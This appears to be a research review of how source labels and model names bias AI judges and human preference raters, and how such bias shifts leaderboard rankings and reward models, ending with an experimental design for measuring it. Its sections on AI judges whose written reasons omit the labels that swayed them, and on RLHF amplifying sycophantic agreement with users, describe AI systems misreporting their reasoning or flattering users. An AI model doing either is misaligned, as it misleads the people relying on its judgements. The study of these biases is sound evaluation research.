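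On the 200 questions, average self-preference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, a drop of 0.094 places (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148). Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven competing answers, so the bias with names hidden equals about 18 percentage points in head-to-head wins, and showing names reduced it by about 1.3 points. Self-preference fell for seven of the eight judges, but only Claude Opus 5's drop was significant after correction for multiple tests.

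When judges saw the models' names, the gap between a model's ranking of its own answers and the other judges' ranking of them shrank. The gap should have grown if seeing a competitor's name made judges rank its answers lower, so this is the best evidence against reactive devaluation in AI judges. The main weakness is that each model wrote one answer per question and each judge ranked the answers once per condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rankings would vary if it were repeated.

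### Why the two results look so different

The results conflict partly because they were measured differently. Suppose Claude's name moves an answer up one place for all eight judges. The rank Claude gives its own answer and the average rank the other judges give it both improve by one, so self-preference stays the same. The measure used by Ansari and colleagues therefore can't detect the effect of a reputation that all the judges share, which was the main finding from the blog posts. Names could have changed which model came first in the medical rankings without increasing any judge's self-preference.

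The same subtraction makes the blog-post results look less inconsistent with the other results. Without names, Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time and the other judges chose them 7% to 12% of the time, a gap of at least 33 points. With true names, the figures were 11% for Gemini and about 1% or less for the others, a gap of 10 or 11 points. Showing the names therefore reduced Gemini's self-preference in that experiment too, while also making all the judges choose Gemini's posts much less often.

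The effect of a name also depends on the type of verdict. A slight preference for a name changes a separate rating or a ranking of eight answers only slightly, but it can decide a vote between closely matched posts, and preference labels are more like those votes.

True names may also give a judge less new information than false ones. Recent models can often identify which company's model wrote a text. When they can, a true name confirms what the style already suggests, while a false name contradicts it. This can't be the whole explanation, because true names alone cut Gemini's votes for itself from 45% to 11%.

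Newer judges may react less to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three recent models on four documents he had written, including an exam answer and a book extract. He asked each model to score the writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, which was neutral, contained a person's name, or attributed the document to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

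| Judge | Rival's name compared with neutral filename | Own name compared with rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.28 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.18 | +0.05 |

Only Gemini's scores dropped in a way that looks like a penalty on rivals, and roughly three-quarters of that drop applied to any AI company's name. Gemini's own name also lowered scores by about 0.13 points (the sum of the two figures in its row), only 0.05 points less than a rival's name did. Claude gave higher scores to documents with a rival's name than to documents with its own name or none.

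Some individual documents showed larger effects than these averages. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. Each figure is precise because the test was repeated many times, but four documents are too few to establish how the labels would affect others. The way the document reached the judge also seemed to matter. In a small additional check, Claude's name raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the judge opened an uploaded file. In a second study, with 90 texts written by language models, Popov found some self-preference, and the effect of the labels still depended on the document.

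The average shifts are much smaller than the largest ones in the blog-post experiment, which were equivalent to 1.2 points on the same scale. Newer models may react less, but the texts and instructions also differed, and nobody seems to have given old and new judges the same test.

The effect isn't always small on medical questions either. Kothari and Gupta (2025), in *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had GPT-4o choose between answers by GPT-4 and answers by smaller models trained for the task. GPT-4o showed little bias while the names were hidden. When they revealed which answer was GPT-4's and asked again, the result moved 13 points in GPT-4's favour. This was a side experiment in which one judge showed the bias, and it had no significance test. Asking a model to reconsider may also change its answer, whatever the new information is.

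### What the prompt says about the judge

An AI judge can favour its own company's name only if it can link that name to itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" next to each. On ChatGPT's public website, it nearly always put its own name with the pleasant words. Through the interface that programmers use, which gives the model no information about its identity, it favoured its own name in 53% of its answers, close to chance.

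Adding one line to the prompt then reversed GPT-4o's preferences. It favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but in 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Its preference for OpenAI over Google likewise fell from 98% to 10%.

Gemini may have marked down its own name in the blog-post experiment because it hadn't been told which model it was. Saraf and colleagues don't mention giving the judges this information, and without it, Gemini may have treated "Gemini" as just another product name with a weak reputation.

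The assigned identity also influenced more practical judgements. Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate, on a seven-point scale, the safety of a chatbot that a hospital was considering. When GPT-4o was correctly told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12. Across similar tests with job candidates, security software and the medical chatbot, the ratings significantly favoured the assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Instructing the models to be neutral made almost no difference.

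Of the experiments on AI judges, this one comes closest to reactive devaluation, because the same name helped or hurt a product depending on which side the judge was on. But the judges read only descriptions of the products, not their output, so the name was one of the few facts they had. A judge comparing two responses can read both. A prompt that says "You are Gemini" may also lead a model to answer as a loyal representative of Gemini would. Lehr and colleagues argue against this explanation because telling the judges to be neutral barely changed the results, but a model playing a part might also ignore that instruction.

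AI judges can favour work labelled as their own even when the label doesn't name a model or company. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", so reputation can't explain its results. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with scores given without labels, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

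The effect is smaller when an answer can be right or wrong. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked 40 versions of various language models to rate how reliable an answer was, also on a seven-point scale. Telling a model that the answer was its own rather than another model's raised the rating by 0.105 points, about a quarter of the difference for the story selections.

That higher rating didn't make the models more likely to leave errors in place. In a related test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test could not show a difference between them. A separate test of 18 versions on 60 public reasoning questions is more informative. The "own" label again raised ratings by about 0.10 points, but when the proposed answer was wrong, final accuracy under the two labels differed by only 0.11 percentage points (95% interval from −1.25 to 1.45).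 Two other groups of models also showed no clear difference in accuracy.

For preference labels, this suggests that a source label is unlikely to make a judge prefer an answer the judge can see is wrong, though it could still affect which of two nearly equal answers the judge prefers.

### Why self-preference survives blinding

In the medical experiment, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, even with the names hidden. This self-preference was about 13 times as large as the change caused by showing the names.

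A judge can prefer its own writing without recognising it. If training has taught a model that a good medical answer opens with a recommendation and then lists exceptions, it will tend to write answers that way and to reward other answers that do the same. Lehr and colleagues compare this to a person who imitates an admired author and likes the result for its style, not because they wrote it. Ansari and colleagues likewise suggest that their judges were responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. They also cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next words are easy for a model to predict. A model can usually predict its own text easily.

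The story experiment partially tests this explanation, because the judges saw only lists of ready-made sentences, not any model's writing. Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale.

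With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points, so the result depends partly on that exclusion. However, another analysis of all ten, which let self-preference vary by judge, also found no significant effect. The selections still differed by model, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. These differences in content were apparently not enough to produce self-preference, which suggests that wording and layout matter. Medical answers are different because the models may also give different answers about the right treatment.

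Recognition could still add to the effect. A judge that can recognise its own writing, as Claude often did with political analyses, may treat a response as its own even when it isn't labelled. The medical results don't separate the effect of recognition from that of shared taste, and removing names would eliminate neither.

Measured self-preference also depends on whether judges score or rank the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. A strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own first. Rankings are the better guide to preference labels because a label records only which response was preferred.

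Self-preference can favour one company in a cross-company comparison, as a rival's name could, but for a different reason. In the full set of questions, self-preference ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of judge mattered far more than whether the judge saw names.

### Labels that name a country

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether national labels change how much AI judges agree with a statement. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same four models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, including no stated author, "a person from China", and the name of each model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

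All four judges agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China than with statements shown without an author. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points out of 100. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Grok. Labels that said only "a person" or "an LLM" changed average ratings by less than one point.

DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was described as "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models compared each statement with the view they expected from someone of that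 nationality. In effect, the models rated how well a statement fit its author instead of how much they agreed with it, which explains the drops better than hostility to China does.

A company's name could have the same effect on political prompts. When DeepSeek was told that it had written a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, its agreement with the statement fell from 50% to 0%. A judge might likewise penalise a response labelled as DeepSeek's for departing from the Chinese government's position, and penalise a recipe with the same label less. But the ratings measured agreement, not quality, so we can't use the size of the drop to estimate the effect on preference labels.

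### Explanations that leave out the label

Reading the reasons an AI judge gives for its verdict is an unreliable way to find a source effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, attached a label to each text, and then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the judges' choices and how often the written reasons mentioned the label.

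Swapping the labels "human" and "large language model" moved choices by 6 to 45 percentage points, depending on the judge and the type of text. These labels appeared in at most 2% of the judges' stated reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories moved by 71 points when one story was labeled 1950 and the other 2025, but the dates never appeared in its reasons. In a smaller study, *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found no mention of any label in GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations.

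A judge that mentions a label isn't necessarily using it, so its explanations alone may not show which labels matter. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, but swapping the ethnicities moved its choices by only 3 points. When the labels described authors as educated or uneducated, it mentioned them 76% of the time, and swapping them moved its choices by 51 points.

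Labels can also produce a preference between texts from the same source. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which five open models compared two summaries written by the same language model, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of older machine-learning software. Depending on the judge, the labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the verdict they favoured. None of these labels named competing companies, but it is reasonable to infer that judges would also leave a rival's name out of their reasons.

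### What AI judges can show about people

These experiments are weak evidence about human raters, even though they use more realistic labels than most human studies. An AI judge has no salary, colleagues or shares that depend on which company wins. Its reaction to a name comes from its training and its prompt, and one line in the prompt can reverse it.

The large numbers of verdicts are also less informative than they look. Scoring one document 152 times with the same model is more like questioning one person 152 times than 152 people once. Eight judges from four companies are a small sample even of AI models, and they can share tendencies because they were trained on much of the same text.

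Direct comparisons between people and AI judges don't give a reliable way to predict how one group will respond to labels from how the other does. In Haverals and Martin's study, human and AI labels influenced AI judges more than people, but in Nahar and colleagues' study they had a clear effect only on people. The blog-post experiment suggests that a company's reputation may affect a rater more than any rivalry with it, which would be worth testing on people.

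## How far would biased labels move a reward model or a ranking?

If raters favoured their own company by 0.4 in log-odds, a rival's model would lose about 69 points on the Elo scale that many public rankings use, or about 21 points if only 30% of the raters knew which model wrote each response. A reward model trained on the same labels receives no company names, so it would give lower scores to the rival's writing style, even when the model from the raters' own company wrote that way.

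Nobody has measured the source shift in working raters, so every value of δ used here, and every result calculated from one, is illustrative. The true value for contractors may well be close to zero, but the evidence does not rule out values such as 0.2 or 0.4.

### The shift in a ranking

The source shift enters the Bradley–Terry formula as one extra term:

P(own preferred to rival) = σ(r_own − r_rival + δ)

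Here δ is the advantage that the names give the home company's response. When the two responses are equally good, their scores cancel, leaving only δ. The rival's response wins 45% of the time if δ is 0.2 and 40% if δ is 0.4.

Rankings often convert these scores to an Elo-type scale, borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds therefore equals 400 / ln(10), or about 173.7, points.

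| Illustrative δ | Rival's share if all raters know the source | Points lost | Rival's share if 30% know | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 17 | 49.3% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 35 | 48.5% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 42.6% | 52 | 47.8% | 16 |
| 0.4 | 40.1% | 69 | 47.0% | 21 |

The last two columns average over two groups of raters. With δ at 0.4, the 30% who know the source choose the home response 59.9% of the time, and the other 70% choose it half the time. Together they choose it 53% of the time, which is 0.12 in log-odds, or 21 points. The result would be the same if every rater guessed the source and was right 65% of the time, which is about how accurate the Carnegie Mellon researchers were by eye.

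Most raters would still choose a clearly better response. If 80% of unbiased raters would choose the rival's response, 73% would still choose it when δ is 0.4. A model with a large lead would also stay ahead. In Arena's early data, GPT-4 Turbo led Claude 2.1 by 1.15 in log-odds, or about 200 points, so it would still have led after losing 69. But a model with a 15-point lead would fall behind if it lost 21 points.

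A ranking gives each model a single score, so the full shift appears in the gap between the home company's model and its rivals. If raters treat all rivals alike, the order among the rivals stays the same.

### Why more labels don't remove it

Suppose a ranking compares two equally good models, and biased raters lower one model's score by 21 points. After 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error on the gap is also about 21 points, so the bias could be mistaken for chance. After 100,000 votes, the margin is about 2 points but the bias is still 21, so the extra votes make the wrong result look more certain.

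Unlike bias, random errors do not favour either company, but they make real differences look smaller. If a software fault reversed a random 25% of labels, a response that should win 69% of the time would win about 60%, and one that should win 50% would still win 50%. With enough labels, a reward model can still learn which responses are better.

In experiments, reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed the trend the researchers had found with clean labels, though a little less closely. They suspect that noisy labels require more samples. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, when a quarter of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532,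 close to chance, when all were.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why a consistent error is harder to remove. The paper is about stress among raters rather than rivalry, and it offers a hypothesis without data, but the same arithmetic applies. The average shift across all labels is the share of labels affected times the shift in those labels. In the paper's example, stress affects 20% of labels and shifts them by 15 percentage points, so the overall preference moves from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gains a false score difference of 0.12, the same as in the example where 30% of raters know the source. The number of labels isn't part of the calculation, so collecting more of them wouldn't reduce the error.

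Raters who share an employer can also make a dataset less informative than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, are only as informative as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels, but workers on one project who have all heard which model they must beat, as on the Bard project, could well share a bias.

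Collecting more labels helps when raters have opposite loyalties, because the shifts in their labels largely cancel out, but not when most raters lean the same way, as a company's employees might.

Even a consistent error can be harmless if it is unrelated to which model wrote the response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in how raters used the rating scale, and it barely changed the reward model's performance. This is probably because such a shift affects responses of every style equally, so the reward model can't link it to a particular trait. A shift against one company can be linked to a trait, because that company's model has its own writing style.

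### A penalty on style

Suppose a harmless trait, such as an unusual way of spacing dashes, appears in 90% of the rival's responses and 10% of the home company's. The responses are otherwise equally good, and raters who see the names favour the home company by δ. The reward model's input is only the text, so it can fit the labels only by giving responses with the trait a lower score.

How large a penalty would it learn? Let d be 1 when only the rival's response has the trait, −1 when only the home response has it, and 0 when both or neither do. These cases make up 81%, 1% and 18% of pairs. If the penalty is w, it predicts an advantage of w × d for the home response, while the labels show an advantage of δ. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, picks the w that makes the average squared error smallest:

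w = δ × (0.81 − 0.01) / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.98δ

So about 98% of the shift goes to the trait. Actual reward models minimise a different loss, based on the Bradley–Terry formula, but the result here is nearly the same.

With δ at 0.4, the penalty is 0.39. It applies to every response with the trait, including the tenth of the home company's responses that have it, but not to the tenth of the rival's responses that lack it. If the home model writes two equally good responses and only one has the trait, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the one with the trait 40% of the time. The same would be true of two such responses from a third company or a person.

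Real styles consist of many traits. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could identify a model more accurately than chance from the first few words of a response, so a reward model has many clues to use. If ten independent traits each followed the 90% and 10% pattern, the penalty on each would be only 12% of δ, or about 0.05 when δ is 0.4. Together, the ten penalties would reproduce 97% of the average gap between the two companies, compared with 78% for a single trait. A developer who examined the traits one at a time could easily dismiss each penalty.

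Correcting one trait may not be enough either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use a similar least-squares calculation to measure how much a reward model relies on each trait. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long responses. Its responses became shorter but also more overconfident, and it answered fewer factual questions correctly. They also note that many different scoring rules can fit the same preference labels, however many labels there are. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the labels alone whether raters dislike a trait or only the company associated with it.

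### Pairs from a single model

When both responses come from the same model, the shift caused by truthful names cancels out, as a penalty on all AI writing would. There are also few differences in the text that the shift could become associated with. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could barely tell apart responses that one model produced under different sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words.

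Such pairs also weaken the penalty learned from other pairs. Two responses from the home model differ in the trait 18% of the time, and since the raters' choices in those pairs don't depend on it, they are evidence that the trait is harmless. If half the training pairs are of this kind, the penalty becomes

w = δ × (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.80δ

That is a small improvement for so many harmless pairs. To cut the penalty to half of δ, more than four-fifths of the training pairs would have to come from the home model alone. A developer is safer with fewer cross-company labels, but even if only 10% of the pairs include a rival, the reward model still applies about a third of the shift to the trait.

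This calculation assumes that raters know the true source. If they aren't shown model names and guess the source from style, they may mistake a home response with the trait for one of the rival's and mark it down. The labels then penalize the trait directly, and pairs of responses from a single model strengthen that penalty instead of weakening it.

### When the source is good evidence

A rater may be right to doubt a reference from a model that often invents them, but the resulting preference label can still mislead a reward model. Suppose two companies' models give identical answers and the rater trusts one company more. The rater may reasonably prefer that company's answer, but a reward model whose input doesn't include the company must give both the same score. It can't learn that a reference is more likely to be false when a particular company's model supplied it. It can learn only that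 responses in the unreliable model's style lose more often. It then gives a lower score to a truthful response in that style, but not to a response in another style that contains an invented reference. If the rater checked the reference and marked the response down only when the reference was false, the label would be based on the response's content.

Reputation causes a different problem in a ranking. A model's reputation comes from its earlier answers, so a vote based on that reputation counts those answers again. A model that has recently improved would keep losing votes for mistakes it no longer makes.

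### How far experiments support the example

No one seems to have published an experiment comparing a reward model trained on labels from raters who saw company names with one trained on labels from raters who didn't. But researchers have planted harmless traits in training data and found that reward models learn to reward them.

The experiment closest to the 90% and 10% example comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in a public dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested reward models on pairs in which the phrase appeared at random in 30% of both kinds. A standard reward model trained on the altered data picked the better response 59.2% of the time, 11.4 points less often than one trained on the original data.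 It scored 5.8 points lower on outside benchmarks.

However, Yang and colleagues planted a much stronger pattern than a source shift would produce. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was chosen 16 times out of 17, a shift of about 2.8 in log-odds and seven times the illustrative value of 0.4. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn an irrelevant trait, but a realistic source shift should reduce accuracy far less. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports a similar test in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers during training. In the worst case, when that link no longer held, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly less often than a random one.

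A few biased pairs can shift a reward model if nothing else in the training data contradicts them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every response containing bold type from a training set, then added pairs in which a response with bold type beat the same response without it. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, the same proportion raised the preference from 51% to 77.5%. In these pairs, the trait was the only difference, and the response with the trait was always preferred. Bias from knowing the source is much less consistent, because it only makes raters more likely to choose one response, and the two responses also differ in substance.

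Real training data contain imbalances closer in size to the illustrative shifts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one response used technical jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, or 0.18 in log-odds. For lists and similar structure, the figure was 65.5%, or 0.64. The team then rewrote responses to add one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On jargon, four reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, usually because the models favored the version with jargon. On structure, the models mostly agreed with the judges, so a larger imbalance doesn't always lead to a worse reward model.

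Across all five traits in the study, the correlation between how much of a trait a response had and whether it was preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. These correlations don't establish that the training labels caused the model's preferences, since a reward model may also inherit a preference for jargon, for example, from the language model it was built on. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the response with the trait was labeled as the worse one, the average difference between the models' and people's rates of choosing such responses fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points, so the labels have at least some influence on these preferences.

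In an extreme version of the source shift, the model's name alone decides the label. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such labels in safety training, always marking GPT-4o's response as better than that of the smaller model being trained. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A simple classifier could separate the winning and losing responses almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Yet the resulting Llama-3.1-8B model gave harmful answers to 56% of test attacks, compared with 16% when both responses in each pair came from the model itself and a reward model chose the winner.

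The model had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style rather than what made an answer safe. The damage was limited to safety, since scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. Controlling for length, format or relevance in similar data did not solve the problem, so the traits responsible remain unknown. Mixing sources also did some harm when a reward model chose the preferred answers by score, so the labelling rule can't explain the whole difference.

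There is evidence that a preference for a style reaches other companies' models, so a penalty on style might too. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral-7B on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the copies. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the copy trained on its own answers, with win rates averaging 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates. The copies belonged to neither company, so the judges' preference must have followed what the copies had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the effect was close to zero. The judges were reacting to text, not names, so the experiment supports only the last step of the style example, in which a preference passes to a new writer along with the style.

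The effect of biased labels also depends on the reward model's design. Some reward models score a response only on a written list of qualities, called a rubric. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) explains that such a model has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information the rubric leaves out. If the rubric covers accuracy and relevance but not punctuation, the model has no obvious way to learn a dislike of a rival model's dashes, though that dislike could still affect a quality the rubric does include. The same study found that a rubric-based reward model learned from an AI judge's preferences to favour agreement with the user, although the judge's written instructions discouraged it.

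### What the language model learns from the scores

Training a language model on the reward model's scores can turn a small penalty into a large change in behaviour. In the ideal case, where training reaches the best balance between a high score and staying close to the original model, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the effect on the odds of writing one response instead of another:

new odds = old odds × e^(change in score difference / λ)

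The number λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the trait appears in 10% of the home model's responses, the penalty is 0.39, and λ is 0.1. The odds of the trait appearing fall by a factor of about 50, and its frequency drops to about 0.2%. Real training is less exact and often stops earlier, so this drop is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

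Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, mathematically analyzed a related bias, models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If raters prefer agreement, the reward model learns to prefer it too, and further training strengthens the bias. Their proof assumes unlimited labels, so the bias cannot come from having too few. They also prove that only "mixed pairs", in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can create the gap in scores. In the style example, the equivalent pairs are those with one home response and one rival response.

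Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user than to responses that corrected the user. Generating more candidate answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. This is an imperfect parallel to source effects, because agreement is visible in the text, whereas a reward model can identify a rival model's response only by its style.

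Their analysis also implies a limit on the damage. When training pressure is weak, the change in behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the model's responses that already show the trait. That product is 0.09 for a trait in 10% of the home model's responses, but about 0.01 for a trait in 1% of them. A penalty on the rival's style would therefore have little effect on a home model that rarely writes that way.

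Biased labels in a ranking therefore hurt the rival, but in a reward model they mainly affect the company that collected them. It would do that company no harm if its model stopped spacing dashes a certain way. But Desai and colleagues found that pointing out gaps in the evidence is typical of GPT's writing, so a competitor whose raters marked down GPT's responses could end up training its own model to point out such gaps less often.

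## How could a laboratory measure the effect in its own data?

A laboratory that collects preference labels on pairs of responses from different companies' models could measure the effect among its own raters with a few thousand extra judgements. It would show them the same pairs under randomly chosen source names and count how often the names change the choice. The hard parts are choosing the names, recruiting enough raters and deciding whether to give them false information about the source.

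### Which names go on which responses

Each pair contains one response from the laboratory's own model and one from a rival model. The conditions differ only in how the responses are labeled. A response can be labeled with the name of the laboratory's model, the rival model, or a well-known model from an unrelated company, or it can have no label. In every condition, the researchers record how often raters choose the response that the laboratory's model actually wrote.

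Let h, v and u be the amounts that the home, rival and unrelated names add to a response's score, in log-odds.

| Name on the home model's response | Name on the rival's response | Change in log-odds of choosing the home model's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 (baseline) |
| Own | Rival | h − v |
| Rival | Own | v − h |
| Own | Unrelated | h − u |
| Rival | Unrelated | v − u |

The source shift δ is h − v, the value for the laboratory's own name minus the value for the rival's. Including an unrelated name, with value u, lets the laboratory split δ into loyalty (h − u) and reactive devaluation (u − v). If h is 0.15 higher than u, and u is 0.05 higher than v, then δ is 0.2 and reactive devaluation accounts for a quarter of it. General distrust of AI cancels out of these differences because it lowers all three values equally.

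A suitable unrelated company may be hard to find, because most well-known AI developers compete with one another. A few weeks before the experiment, the researchers could ask raters which companies they see as competitors, then use a well-known company that few raters mention.

Some of these names are false, because each name has to appear on both models' texts. If the rival's name appeared only on the rival's responses, the laboratory could compare those pairs with the same pairs unnamed. But it couldn't tell whether raters would mark down any response with that name or only one that reads like the rival's. A rater who thinks Claude refuses too often might mark down a refusal under Claude's name but not a recipe. Raters who recognise the rival's style also learn little from a true name, so using only true names could understate the effect.

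*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), which contains the same trust scores as *Label Effects*, tested whether the label's effect depends on who actually wrote the text by pairing both human and AI texts with human and AI labels. The effect did not differ significantly between human and AI texts (p = 0.71), though 40 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

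### The quantity to estimate

Suppose raters choose the home model's response 50% of the time without names, and 45% of the time when it carries the rival's name and the other response carries the home name. The source effect is a drop of five percentage points, and the source shift is

δ = ln(0.50 / 0.50) − ln(0.45 / 0.55) = 0.20

The same δ would lower an 80% win rate only to 77%, so the researchers should estimate δ within pairs instead of converting one pooled win rate to δ. If half the home responses win 90% of the time and half win 10%, a δ of 0.2 lowers the pooled win rate from 50% to 48.2%. Converting that drop to δ gives 0.07, about a third of the true value.

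A regression avoids the problem:

log-odds of choosing the home response = a (for the pair) + b (for the rater) + δ × L

L is 1 when both names are true, −1 when they are swapped, and 0 when there are none. The term a accounts for how good the two responses are, and b for a rater's general taste for the home model's writing. Arena already adds similar terms to its Bradley–Terry regression to adjust its ranking for length, headers and lists. The equation assumes that true and swapped names have equal and opposite effects, but they may not. Swapped names changed choices more than true ones on the summaries in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so the laboratory should also estimate the two effects separately.

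### How many judgements it takes

A test with 80% power at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. A slightly simplified version of the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives the number of judgements per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between preference rates of 45% and 50% takes about 1,560 preference labels in each group. Comparing the two versions with the model names swapped doubles the difference, to 45% against 55%, and reduces the number needed to about 390 per group.

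| Illustrative δ | Names against no names | True names against swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,270 (47.5% and 50%) | 1,570 (47.5% and 52.5%) |
| 0.2 | 1,560 (45% and 50%) | 390 (45% and 55%) |
| 0.4 | 385 (40% and 50%) | 94 (40% and 60%) |

These figures assume evenly matched responses. If the home response wins 80% of the time without names, detecting a δ of 0.2 against the unnamed baseline takes about 2,300 judgements per condition. To reduce the number needed, a laboratory could use earlier blind labels to pick closely matched pairs.

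The figures are also correct only if every judgement is independent, which is false when one rater supplies many of them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the required sample size by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements from the same rater. With 50 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. This raises the requirement from 1,560 judgements per condition to about 3,090, or 62 raters.

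The correlation may be higher than 0.02. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories without seeing which model wrote them. The differences between the students' overall preferences correspond to correlations of roughly 0.06 to 0.15. At those values, collecting 50 judgements per rater would multiply the required sample by about four to eight. Seven people is a small sample for this estimate, and taste probably matters more in fiction than in everyday questions. A laboratory can measure the correlation in its own labels before it starts.

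The laboratory can also ask each rater for fewer judgements. With ten per rater, a correlation of 0.1 between the same rater's judgements only about doubles the number of judgements needed. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that a study with a fixed number of judgements has much less statistical power when they come from only a few people.

The swapped comparison also lets researchers shuffle the two names for every pair, so each rater sees both correct and swapped names. A rater's steady preference for one model's writing then affects both conditions equally and cancels out, leaving mainly the differences in how strongly raters react to names. The unnamed condition is harder to mix in, because raters who see names on only some pairs will wonder why. It is safer to show some raters names throughout and others none.

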